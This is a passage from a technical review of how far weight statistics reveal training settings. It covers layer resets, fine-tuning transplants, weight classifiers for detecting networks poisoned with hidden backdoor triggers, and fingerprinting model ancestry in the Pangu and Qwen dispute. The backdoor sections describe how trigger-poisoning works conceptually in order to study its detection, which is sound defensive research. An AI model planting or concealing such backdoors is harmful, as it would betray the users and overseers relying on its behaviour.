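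A stricter test uses a second, independent collection. In *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) (not the group that surveyed weight-space learning) predicted self-reported ethnicity from brain connections in two groups of 822 and 472 people. The patterns from the two groups correlated at 0.73, but the ethnicity pattern also correlated at −0.70 with the pattern for predicting income, even though the ethnicity model controlled for income. So a pattern can be reproducible without showing which of several related differences produced it.

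## Information in a layer, the classifier's use of it and the network's dependence on it

Suppose a layer statistic passes all these checks, so that the setting really did change it. The last premise of the argument, that the setting had its effect in the layer the statistic comes from, can still fail, because "effect" can mean several things. The layer's parameters may contain *information* about the setting. The meta-classifier may make *use* of that layer. Or the network's behaviour may *depend* on what the setting changed there. Each claim needs its own test and can be true while another is false:

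| Claim | Test | Case where it holds but another claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Fit a new classifier on this layer alone and score it on new networks | Another layer carries the same signal, and the existing classifier relies on that one (no use) |
| Use | Shuffle the layer's statistics between networks without refitting, and see whether accuracy falls | The classifier recognises the optimiser from a bias that batch normalisation cancels (no dependence) |
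| Dependence | Change the layer inside the network and measure the network's behaviour | The setting rearranges weights within a filter, which alters the output but not the weights' mean, variance or percentiles (no information in these statistics) |

Two studies of language models found that a layer can contain clear information that the model's output barely depends on. Both examined activations rather than parameters. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) examined how a model represents the size of numbers. The representation was most orderly at layer 23, but pushing the activations along the "size" direction there moved the model's answers only 1.22 times as much as pushing them in a random direction. At layer 5, where the representation was only modestly orderly, the ratio was 4.07, although the effect itself was small, at 2.8 percentage points. *Refit the Probe*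 (2026) found that deleting the direction a linear probe reads had almost no effect at the last block of either model, although the probe was most accurate there.

### The removal test in the 2020 supplement

One experiment by Eilertsen and colleagues seems to contradict their main text, where they attribute most of the optimiser differences to the biases of the convolutional layers. They used a preliminary sample of about 2,000 networks with batch normalisation and 2,000 without, trained under less varied settings than the main collection. They fitted deep meta-classifiers that take 5,000 consecutive parameters at a time as input. They then removed all biases and normalisation values from the networks and ran the same classifiers again without refitting. Accuracy did not change significantly, and they concluded that most of the information is in the filters and weight matrices.

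The biases and the filters can each contain most of the information about the optimiser if that information is duplicated. Identifying one of three equally common optimisers requires $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. If the biases alone are enough to identify the optimiser, they contain all 1.58 bits. If the filters alone are also enough, they contain the same 1.58 bits, and the biases and filters together still contain only 1.58. Their separate shares therefore add up to 200 per cent.

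The removal test shows that the remaining parameters are enough for these classifiers. It does not show how much information about the optimiser the biases contain, because a classifier that never learned to use the biases would perform just as well without them, even if they identified the optimiser perfectly.

These classifiers also had few chances to learn it. In the shared architecture of the main collection, biases and normalisation values make up 1,260 of the 92,868 parameters, and they sit in short runs between long blocks of weights. A stretch of 5,000 parameters from a random position contains none of them 81 per cent of the time. Removing them changes nothing in those stretches, so even a large loss of accuracy near the biases would mostly be averaged out. The preliminary networks may have had other shapes, but the same problem arises wherever weight matrices are large.

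The linear classifier's features, by contrast, keep far more detail about the biases than about the weights, so the two results partly reflect differences in the classifiers' inputs. The 2020 study did not test where the information is, which would require comparing a classifier fit on the biases alone, one fit on all the other parameters, and one fit on all the parameters together.

The same experiment compared the networks with and without batch normalisation. The optimiser was slightly easier to recognise in the normalised networks, and the dataset slightly harder. The first difference would be expected if cancelled biases drift, but it is weak evidence because it is small and the sample is preliminary.

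### Failed runs and correlated settings

Because the settings were assigned at random, we can claim that a setting changed a statistic, but only across the full collection of runs. Eilertsen and colleagues fitted their classifiers on the successful runs, and whether a run succeeds depends on its settings.

Take 400 runs, with invented success rates, in which the filter variance depends on the initialisation and not at all on the optimiser:

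| Optimiser and initialisation | Runs started | Successful runs | Filter variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, Glorot | 100 | 98 | 0.01 |
| Adam, random normal | 100 | 96 | 1 |
| Momentum, Glorot | 100 | 98 | 0.01 |
| Momentum, random normal | 100 | 60 | 1 |

Before the selection, the average filter variance is 0.505 for both optimisers. Among the selected networks, it is 0.50 for Adam and 0.39 for momentum, because 49 per cent of the selected Adam networks have random normal weights, compared with 38 per cent of the selected momentum networks. Anyone who sees only the selected networks would conclude that Adam increases the filter variance.

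Failures alone do not cause this. Let $p(o,i)$ be the success rate for optimiser $o$ and initialisation $i$. The two settings stay independent among the survivors exactly when

$$p(o,i) = a(o)\,b(i)$$

for some factors $a$ and $b$, which means that a bad initialisation multiplies every optimiser's success rate by the same number. The 2020 results make that unlikely, since momentum networks coped much worse than the others with the poor initialisation schemes.

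The effect is limited, however. The invented example loses 12 per cent of its runs, the same share as the real collection with the shared architecture. With equal numbers of Adam and momentum networks, guessing "Adam" whenever the variance is high would be right 56 per cent of the time instead of 50. If all 48 failures were momentum runs with random normal weights, the figure would be 58 per cent. Such selection can give a filter statistic a spurious coefficient, but it can hardly explain why the optimiser is so easy to recognise.

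Before fitting their deep classifiers, Eilertsen and colleagues balanced the classes by dropping surplus networks at random. This equalises the number of networks per optimiser but leaves the mix of initialisation schemes within each optimiser unchanged. In the example, about 49 per cent of 158 randomly chosen Adam networks would still have random normal initialisation. Comparing networks within each initialisation scheme avoids this error, but other settings can be confounded in the same way. The dataset is one such setting, because runs on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 failed more often than runs on MNIST.

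### Run length as an intermediate cause

The optimiser can also change a statistic by changing how long the run lasts, because the stopping rules depend on accuracy. Eilertsen and colleagues found that runs on STL-10, where accuracy fluctuates more from epoch to epoch, sometimes stopped too early when the combination of settings was difficult.

Suppose the variance of a layer's weights grows by 0.001 per epoch under every optimiser, and that Adam runs last 30 epochs on average and momentum runs 50. The layer's final variance then differs by 0.02 on average between the two. The optimiser caused this difference, but only by changing the run length, since the variance grows at the same rate under both. Whether the effect comes from the run length or the update rule is irrelevant to identifying an unknown network's optimiser, but it matters a great deal when explaining what Adam does to a layer.

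It is better to compare all runs at the same epoch than to compare only runs of equal length, which brings back the selection problem. In this example, a 50-epoch run is typical for momentum but unusual for Adam, and such an Adam run may have had an unusually low learning rate. Every run lasted at least 20 epochs, so the stored snapshots allow a comparison near epoch 20. Both optimisers would then show an increase of 0.02, although the number of updates may still differ.

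### Resetting a trained layer

None of these corrections shows whether the network depends on what changed. Testing that requires altering the layer and running the network. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer of a trained network to its values from before training, left all other layers alone and measured the error without further training. They called a layer *critical* if the network broke down and *ambient* if the error hardly rose.

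In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST, only the first layer was critical. Resetting the other layers to their starting values did little harm, although giving any layer fresh random values reduced the network to guessing. How far a layer's weights had moved from their starting values, measured by the average or the maximum change, had no obvious connection with whether the network needed the change. Layer statistics can therefore show that training moved a layer's weights, but a large movement is not evidence that the network depends on it.

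How much the network depends on one layer also varies with the state of the others. In a deeper network on MNIST, each layer above the first was ambient when reset alone, but resetting all of them together ruined the network. Resetting alternate layers did little harm. So the claim that "the network does not depend on layer 4" applies to a network in which the neighbouring layers are trained.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks in which the same kind of layer never changed at all. The table gives the error rates of ResNet50, a network made of blocks with shortcuts around them:

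| Version of ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| One block reset after training (average) | 9.8% | 38.5% |
| All these blocks fixed at their starting values throughout training | 11.7% | 44.4% |
| All these blocks removed before training | 9.2% | 41.5% |

Freezing the blocks from the start of training did much less damage than resetting them all together after training, because the remaining layers could adapt. A trained network may therefore depend on a layer even if it could have been trained to work without it.

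*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) applied the method to the effect of wrong labels in the training data. A network can match a wrong label only by memorising the example. Rewinding the last layers to earlier epochs hardly affected these examples, though one might expect memorisation to occur there. The layers that mattered for mislabelled examples were similar to those that mattered for correctly labelled ones, and their depth differed between architectures. The wrong labels clearly changed the network's behaviour, but the change was not confined to a single layer.

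The released 2020 collection would allow the same experiment, since the snapshots of each network begin at or near its starting values, but batch normalisation would complicate it. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) found that resets harmed speech-recognition networks more with batch normalisation than with a method that keeps no running averages. A plausible reason is that the stored means and variances no longer fit the reset weights. Recomputing them on training images after each reset would show how much of the damage comes from that mismatch. Zhang and colleagues still found clear differences between layers in normalised networks, but in some of them, resetting a layer to its state after one epoch did more harm than resetting it to its starting values.

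### Tuning one block at a time

Resetting shows what a network loses when a change is undone. The reverse experiment changes only one part of the network and measures how much that achieves. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) started with a trained network that had to adapt to new data, trained one block on a small amount of that data and kept everything else fixed.

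The best block to tune depended on how the data had changed. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, tuning the first block gave 82.8 per cent accuracy, against 79.9 per cent for tuning the whole network. When the classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of object, tuning a middle block was best, at 81.2 per cent against 79.3 for the whole network. When the labels were swapped, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on, tuning only the last layer gave 93.8 per cent, against 85.9 for the whole network.

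A two-layer network $f(x) = v^{\top}\phi(Bx)$, where $\phi$ is ReLU, shows why. If a distortion turns every image $x$ into $Ax$, and $A$ is invertible, replacing $B$ by $BA^{-1}$ undoes the distortion exactly, because $BA^{-1}Ax = Bx$. If instead every target $y$ becomes $ty$, replacing $v$ by $tv$ is enough. Changing only $B$ doesn't always work in this second case, because if $t=-1$ and $v$ has only positive entries, the output is never negative whatever $B$ is.

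This gives "the data affected this layer" a testable meaning and reveals a gap in the 2020 coefficients. A difference in labels between datasets would show up mainly in the output layer, but the 480 features apparently include no statistics for that layer.

Lee and colleagues also checked their method against a known answer. They added noise to one block of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and then tuned each block in turn. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

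| Tuned part | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Everything | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

When noise damages any of the three blocks, tuning that block is clearly better than tuning another. The last column is an exception to their conclusion that this holds in general. Tuning block 3 repairs damage to the last layer as well as tuning the last layer does, so the test cannot distinguish between the two. There is no comparable check for the 2020 coefficients. One could train networks in which only one layer gets a different setting and see whether that layer can be identified from the coefficients.

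### Undoing and transplanting changes in fine-tuned models

Recent work of this kind mostly uses large models made by training a published network further, which is called *fine-tuning*. The fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so a layer from one usually still works in the other. Moving a layer between two networks from the 2020 collection makes little sense, because their units are in different arbitrary orders.

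The clearest case of duplication comes from Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*. They fine-tuned the last six blocks of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognise patterns in financial charts. Accuracy rose from 13.6 to 98.5 per cent. Undoing the changes to the value and output weights of the attention layers left accuracy at 98.5 per cent, but keeping only those changes gave 82.2 per cent, which preserved 81 per cent of the gain. Someone relying on the removal test alone would have wrongly concluded that those changes were irrelevant. Keeping only the changes to the fully connected parts preserved 99 per cent of the gain, so the two shares add up to far more than the whole, as they did with the bits.

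Two further measurements support this reading. The value and output changes recovered more of the improvement in the loss than any of ten random sets of changes of the same size, so the number of weights they include doesn't fully explain their success. Undoing them also reduced the margin by which the correct class won, an effect that accuracy didn't show. Duplication was weaker on a harder task, recognising types of aircraft, where undoing the same changes lowered accuracy by 6.1 points and keeping only those changes recovered 43 per cent of the gain.

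The behaviour being measured can also change the answer completely. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, trained the language model Gemma 3 further on texts in 32 languages, which made it worse at reading comprehension. They then restored six layers at a time to their earlier values. In the table, the layers are counted from 1, and the translation score measures overlap with a reference translation:

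| Restored layers | Comprehension (percentage points) | Translation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 6–11 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 11–16 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 28–33 | +0.4 | −18.5 |

The extra training harmed comprehension in the middle layers and did almost no harm in layers 28 to 33, but those late layers contain much of what the model had gained in translation. A coefficient norm gives the same ranking for both tasks, because it ranks layers by how well they reveal the setting, regardless of what the network is later used for.

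Other results are easier to over-interpret. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a study of how often language models give in to a misleading cue in the prompt, transplanted weights in both directions between an original model and its fine-tuned version. Restoring the original weights of a few attention heads in the fine-tuned model left the rate of giving in at 0.81 to 0.82, compared with 0.80 before. Inserting the fine-tuned versions of two early fully connected parts into the original model raised the rate from 0.21 to 0.57. However, the two transplants involved different parts, and the second also raised accuracy without any cue from 0.03 to 0.22, so it may have given the model the basic ability to answer in the chat format.

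In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) kept one third of a model's layers fixed during reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Their scores contradict their conclusion that fixing the late layers eliminates the improvement. The reasoning score rose from 26 to 34 both with normal training and with the late layers fixed, and to 38 with the middle layers fixed. On the score for connecting images with reasoning, the late layers accounted for 2 of the 8 points gained.

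How much a layer changes during fine-tuning is again a poor guide to how much the model gains from training that layer. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning changed one model's last layer about twice as much as its early layers. But in a related model, training only one fifth of the layers worked best when those layers were in the upper middle. The model then scored 37.5 per cent on school mathematics problems, compared with 28 per cent when all layers were trained.

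Whether the location of a change matters can depend on the training method. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) trained only a small subset of the parameters in an add-on to a language model. When the model learned from example answers, random subsets did nearly as well as carefully chosen ones. Under reinforcement learning, training 10,000 randomly chosen parameters left one model's score on mathematics problems almost unchanged at 9.8 per cent, while training 10,000 parameters with consistent gradients raised it to 64.2 per cent. The parameters with consistent gradients moved only 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as the random ones. A meta-classifier could probably detect the training in both sets, though only one set changed what the model could do.

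For networks trained from scratch, a researcher can apply a setting to part of the network during training instead of transplanting layers afterwards. For the 2020 claim about optimisers, the researcher could train some networks with Adam for the convolutional biases and momentum for everything else. If the linear classifier relies on those biases, it should label these networks "Adam". If batch normalisation cancels the biases, these networks should be as accurate as networks trained entirely with momentum.

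## Whether the readings carry over to poisoned networks and language models

All the tests so far compare networks within one collection. A finding such as "the optimiser shows in the convolutional biases" would be much more useful if it also held for networks that someone else trained. Researchers have used weight statistics in this way to recognise networks trained on poisoned data and to identify which language model another descends from.

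### What two collections must share

Suppose each network's statistics are a sum of three parts,

$$x = r + f + e.$$

The baseline $r$ comes from whatever the whole collection has in common, such as a pretrained starting point. The footprint $f$ comes from the setting of interest, and $e$ from everything else that varies. A linear classifier then computes

$$w\cdot x + b = w\cdot r + w\cdot f + w\cdot e + b.$$

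In a new collection with a different baseline $r'$, every score shifts by $w\cdot(r'-r)$. The classifier still ranks the networks correctly, but its cut-off is in the wrong place. If the footprint also has a different direction in the new collection, $w\cdot f$ can be close to zero, and the ranking fails too.

A classifier can also fail on new networks because other influences on the layers have changed, even if the effect being studied has not. In the suppressor example, the score A − B was always right because subtracting B cancelled the effect of run length in A. Suppose that in a second collection run length no longer affects B's layer, so B is always 0. The four kinds of network now score 3, −1, 1 and −3, and half of the guesses are wrong. The optimiser still changes A exactly as before, so a statement about its effect on A's layer would still be true.

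All this assumes that each statistic means the same thing in both collections. Comparing statistics over a whole layer requires a comparable architecture. Comparing single weights also requires the units to be in a matching order.

### Networks with a hidden trigger

An attacker can poison training data by adding a small pattern, the *trigger*, to some examples and giving them a false label. The trained network then has a *backdoor*, or *Trojan*, and works normally until the trigger appears. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked whether a linear classifier can recognise such networks from their weights alone. Each benchmark contained networks of the same architecture, each labelled clean or poisoned. The classifier predicts that label, just as the 2020 classifiers predicted the optimiser or dataset.

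Huster and colleagues tested whether poisoned image classifiers can be detected from the size of their weights, which might be larger because a poisoned network must react strongly to a small pattern. For every *tensor* (all the parameters of one kind in one layer), they computed the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average norm was no better than chance, with an accuracy of 0.5, but a random forest given each tensor's norm separately reached 0.64 on new networks.

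The first result doesn't prove that every individual norm is uninformative, because increases in some layers can cancel out decreases in others when the norms are averaged. The second result doesn't show which layers poisoning affects, because a forest can also use one norm to correct another. Huster and colleagues say they have no strong justification for why these features should work.

### Choosing tensors before weights

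Their own detector uses individual weights as features. This can produce tens or hundreds of millions of features from a hundred or so networks, so they narrow down the features in two steps. They measure performance by the *AUC*, the probability that a random poisoned network gets a higher score than a random clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

First, they fit a logistic regression on each tensor alone, score it on held-out networks and keep the 25 best tensors. Within these, they rank each weight $k$ by

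$$|\mathrm{AUC}_k - 0.5|,$$

keep the top 1,000, and fit the final logistic regression on those.

Choosing tensors first matters because they differ greatly in size. A normalisation layer may have 64 values and a table of word embeddings 20 million. With 50 clean and 50 poisoned networks, the AUC of an uninformative weight has a standard deviation of about 0.058. If 20 million such weights vary independently, about a thousand of them will be more than 0.23 away from 0.5 by chance. A normalisation value with a genuine AUC of 0.70 would rank below these and be left out. When Huster and colleagues omitted the tensor step, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.91 on question-answering models and from 0.99 to 0.98 on an image task.

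Fitting a classifier on one tensor at a time also directly tests for information in a layer. But Huster and colleagues use the resulting ranking only to build a detector, and they draw no conclusions from it about where poisoning changes a network.

### Sorting the weights

Networks that start from different random weights have their units in different arbitrary orders. Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the weights within each tensor, which gives one percentile per weight.

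For example, suppose a clean network has the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and a poisoned one has 0, 0.2 and 1, both in random order. Every position then averages 0.4 in both classes, and no weighted sum of the three positions separates them. After sorting, the last value is always 0.9 for clean networks and 1 for poisoned ones, which separates the two classes perfectly.

The table gives the AUC with and without sorting. The first four rows are networks that started from random weights, and the last three are networks that Huster and colleagues describe as fine-tuned from a common pretrained one:

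| Architecture and training images | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street scenes | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuned networks inherit the order of their units from the pretrained network, so sorting the units discards meaningful positions. It is unclear how much this matters. On the competition's own test networks for the street-scene task, the sorted and unsorted versions both had an AUC of 0.99.

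Sorting keeps each weight in its tensor, so a large coefficient on a sorted value can still be traced to a layer. But neighbouring sorted values are almost identical, which brings back the problem of copies sharing a coefficient.

### Subtracting a common reference

For fine-tuned networks, the detector subtracts the pretrained weights $r$ from those of each network. On its own, this cannot add any information, since

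$$w\cdot(x-r)+b = w\cdot x + (b - w\cdot r),$$

which is the same boundary with another constant. But subtraction worked particularly well together with a second step, dividing each tensor by its own standard deviation.

Suppose the pretrained network has two weights, 1 and −1. A short fine-tuning run changes them to 1.01 and −0.98, and a longer run changes them to 1.1 and −0.8. The differences from the pretrained weights are (0.01, 0.02) and (0.1, 0.2). Dividing each pair by its standard deviation, 0.005 for the first and 0.05 for the second, gives (2, 4) for both, so the result no longer depends on the length of the run. Dividing the fine-tuned weights by their own standard deviations, without first subtracting the pretrained weights, gives about (1.02, −0.98) and (1.16, −0.84), which still differ between the two runs.

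Without the reference, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 on an object-detection task and from 0.97 to 0.90 on question answering. Two other rounds of the competition serve as a control because their networks were trained with reinforcement learning from random starting weights and so had no common reference to subtract. In those rounds, the versions with and without the subtraction have identical scores.

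### New triggers and larger networks

Huster and colleagues also tested whether the detector carries over from one trigger to another. They trained 400 networks on Fashion-MNIST, some clean and some with one of two triggers, a checkerboard or a watermark. When they fitted the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other, the sorted version had an AUC between 0.83 and 1.0, depending on the architecture and which trigger it was fitted on. The unsorted version was mostly at chance. So these two triggers change the networks in similar ways, at least when the task, architecture and training procedure stay the same.

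In one competition round, the networks used to fit the detector and those used to test it came from different distributions and had different triggers. The detector's AUC was 0.52, and no other version of it exceeded 0.56. It was also overconfident, with a cross-entropy of 1.14, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50 per cent. The best competitor reached an AUC of 0.93 by reconstructing the trigger. Because more than the trigger changed in that round, the result does not show which part of the footprint failed to carry over.

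Most of these benchmarks come from TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence community's research agency. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), finds that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when a reference set is available. It is much less effective on large, complex architectures because a Trojan's traces are too faint to stand out statistically. Reconstructing the trigger takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked for images often failed for text, and teams needed a lot of work to adapt them.

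Reese and colleagues also point out that a network can develop something like a backdoor on its own by learning a shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass, and that an attacker may be able to exploit it. A network that nobody poisoned may therefore share some properties with the poisoned ones, so "clean" is a less well-defined class than "trained with Adam".

### Which reference to subtract

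Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, studied the choice of reference itself. From one layer of a fine-tuned image network, they predicted which classes of images it had learned. Their predictor multiplies the layer's matrix by a set of learned vectors, called probes, and passes the results to a small neural network. The table gives its accuracy in per cent for four groups of networks. The networks in a group all descend from the same pretrained model, a ResNet or one of three vision transformers:

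| Subtracted from the layer's weights | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| A random matrix of matching size | 91.2 | 92.3 | 82.5 | 76.8 |
| The pretrained weights | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| The average of the group | 95.4 | 95.5 | 84.8 | 77.8 |
| A learned reference | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

All five versions contain the same information, since the same matrix is subtracted from every network in a group, so the difference must come from how easily the fitting procedure finds it. Consistent with this, the learned reference did well when fitting started from the pretrained weights or the group average, but fell to 89.3 per cent on ResNet when fitting started from random values. The group average works because it contains the pretrained weights plus the average change.

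Layer statistics did badly here. A predictor based on statistics of the kind that Unterthiner and colleagues used scored 65.8 per cent on ResNet and between 50 and 53 per cent on the three transformers. A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes weights very little. Suppose a layer's pretrained weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, and fine-tuning adds independent changes with a standard deviation of 0.001. The new standard deviation is

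$$\sqrt{0.02^2+0.001^2} = 0.020025,$$

an increase of about 0.1 per cent. The statistics of the full weights mostly describe the pretrained model. To learn about the fine-tuning data, a researcher should compute them on the differences.

A reference helps only if the networks share it. When Shin and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of the networks used for fitting with networks from other groups, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell by 3.6 to 5.3 points. On this benchmark, though, automatically clustering 2,988 transformers by their weights recovered the true groups exactly.

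They also used a single small network to interpret the probe results of all four groups. Compared with using a separate network for each group, this lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points on raw weights but only 1.4 points with learned references. So part of the reading carries over between groups with different ancestors once the baselines are removed. Each group still needed its own probes, fitted on labelled networks from that group, so an entirely new group would be a harder test.

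### A fingerprint from standard deviations

Language models raise the question in reverse. There, a researcher has two finished models and wants to know whether one descends from the other. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, proposed to decide this with a layer statistic. An attention layer has four weight matrices, which produce the queries, the keys, the values and the layer's output. For each kind of matrix, they compute the standard deviation of its weights in every layer. This gives a profile over the $L$ layers of model A and another for model B, and they correlate the two:

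$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big((\sigma^A_1,\dots,\sigma^A_L),\ (\sigma^B_1,\dots,\sigma^B_L)\big).$$

If one model has fewer layers, they interpolate its profile to the length of the other's. They also rescale every profile to mean 0 and variance 1, although this does not affect a correlation.

The calculation for fine-tuning suggests that further training hardly changes the profile. The profiles of Llama-3.1-70B and a version that NVIDIA had fine-tuned were practically identical. The same was true of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and two versions that others had trained to reason.

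Yoon and colleagues then compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers concluded that Huawei had derived its model from Alibaba's by *upcycling*, which means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and then training it further. In a mixture of experts, each piece of text passes through only some of several parallel subnetworks.

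Huawei denied this. *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Huawei released the model on 30 June 2025 and that its Noah's Ark Lab answered the accusation on 5 July. The lab said that some basic components drew on open-source code, including code from other language models, and that the source files carry the required copyright notices. It also said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). By then someone had deleted the accusing analysis from GitHub, where it first appeared.

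A developer can reuse another model's code and still train every weight from a random start. The question is therefore whether a correlation of 0.927 can arise without copied weights.

### Other causes of similar profiles

The profile depends on architecture, initialisation and the training recipe as well as ancestry. The size of a matrix and its place in the network influence its gradients. Some initialisation schemes give deeper layers smaller starting weights. The optimiser, learning rate and weight decay all influence how large the weights become. Two developers who follow the same published recipes may therefore get similar profiles from separate runs.

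Smooth profiles correlate easily, too. If the standard deviations of one model rise as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and those of another as 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, the correlation is 0.98, although all they have in common is that both rise. The usual significance test assumes that each layer is an independent observation, which neighbouring layers are not. If neighbouring layers correlate at $a_1$ in one model and $a_2$ in the other, $N$ layers are worth only about

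$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} \approx N\,\frac{1-a_1a_2}{1+a_1a_2}$$

independent ones. With 48 layers and both correlations at 0.9, this is about five. For 48 independent layers, a chance correlation of 0.927 or more would be practically impossible. For five, it happens about once in 85 pairs, and twelve models form 66 pairs. Agreement in all four kinds of matrix makes a coincidence less likely than that, but the four profiles of one model come from the same training run and are not independent either.

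Comparing the *changes* from one layer to the next would be a stricter test. Two unrelated models may both have larger weights in later layers, but there is little reason for them to share the same small rises and falls along the way.

The comparison group was also small and one-sided. Of the fourteen models that Yoon and colleagues list, nine belong to the Qwen series and three to the Llama family, which leaves very few pairs of models from unrelated developers to show what is normal. Their closest precedent for the Pangu case is a Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller one. They describe the similarity as strong but give no correlation to compare with 0.927.

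### Tests on pairs with known ancestry

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, point out that statistical measures like this one may produce false positives. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, supply numbers (this is not the group that studied rounding in attention). They computed the standard-deviation fingerprint for 57 pairs of models with known relationships, together with a statistic of their own called Trace:

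| Relationship | Pairs | Standard-deviation fingerprint | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent developers | 27 | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.03 to 0.62 |
| Same series, mostly different sizes | 10 | 0.57 to 0.99 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Same pretrained model | 20 | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

By these figures, the fingerprint perfectly separates models that share a pretrained ancestor from models that only share a series. But five of the 27 independent pairs score higher than the Pangu and Qwen pair. The highest of these scores, 0.956, is for Llama-2-7B and a DeepSeek model. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B reach 0.984. Their matrices have different sizes, so neither can be a plain copy of the other, and their common recipe is probably the cause.

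The scores may not be comparable with 0.927, however. Trace is based on the Frobenius norm of each matrix. For a matrix of $n$ weights with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is

$$\sqrt{n(\sigma^2+\mu^2)} \approx \sigma\sqrt n,$$

because the mean is close to zero. A given kind of matrix normally has the same $n$ in every layer, so correlating norms should give almost the same result as correlating standard deviations. The main difference is that Trace averages over seven kinds of matrix instead of four, since it includes the feed-forward layers. Yet Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B score 0.93 on the fingerprint and 0.23 on Trace. To reconcile these, the three feed-forward correlations would have to average −0.71. It seems more likely that the two calculations differ in some other way.

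This matters for the dispute because the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Yoon and colleagues found for most pairs looks more like the Trace column. On that scale, no independent pair comes near 0.927, though one pair from the same series, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, reaches 0.930. That figure is doubtful because it dropped to 0.646 when Chen and colleagues added faint noise to the weights, while the same pair's fingerprint stayed at 0.914. Running the original program on all 57 pairs would show which column is the right one to compare against.

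Either way, 0.927 is well below the scores of the 20 pairs with a common ancestor. But those models had only been fine-tuned, whereas the documentation for Huawei's Pangu mentions training on 13 trillion tokens, which could have made a derived model drift that far. The correlation is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove either copying or independence.

### Comparing the weights themselves

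A better test would give a high score to copied weights and a low one to a shared recipe, and Zeng and colleagues designed their method to do this. It uses the words that two models have in common to match up the coordinates of their embeddings, even if someone has reordered the coordinates or flipped their signs. It then compares the query and key matrices with a similarity measure that ignores rotation and overall scale. The method perfectly separated 60 related pairs from 90 unrelated ones. The related models included some with up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training and some upcycled models.

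On the 57 pairs of Chen and colleagues, this method scores every independent pair below 0.01 and every pair with a common ancestor at least 0.997. Nine of the ten pairs from the same series score below 0.09. Chen and colleagues count this as a weakness because they also want to recognise a series, but it is an advantage in a dispute about copying. The tenth pair, Mistral-7B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral, scores 0.67, which suggests that Mixtral inherited weights from the smaller model. The same pair scores 0.986 on the standard-deviation fingerprint. If Mixtral was upcycled from Mistral-7B, this pair is a more useful comparison for Pangu than most of the others.

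Comparing weights also has to deal with deliberate disguise. Multiplying a layer's query matrix by 3 and dividing its key matrix by 3 leaves the attention scores unchanged. If a model's query profile over three layers is 1, 2, 3, the factors 3, 1 and 1/3 turn it into 3, 2, 1, and its correlation with the original falls from 1 to −1. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, avoid this by comparing the singular values of two products, query times key and value times output, in which such factors cancel. Rescaled and reordered copies of Llama-2-7B scored 0.976, as did a version expanded into a mixture of experts. Two unrelated models scored 0 and 0.50.

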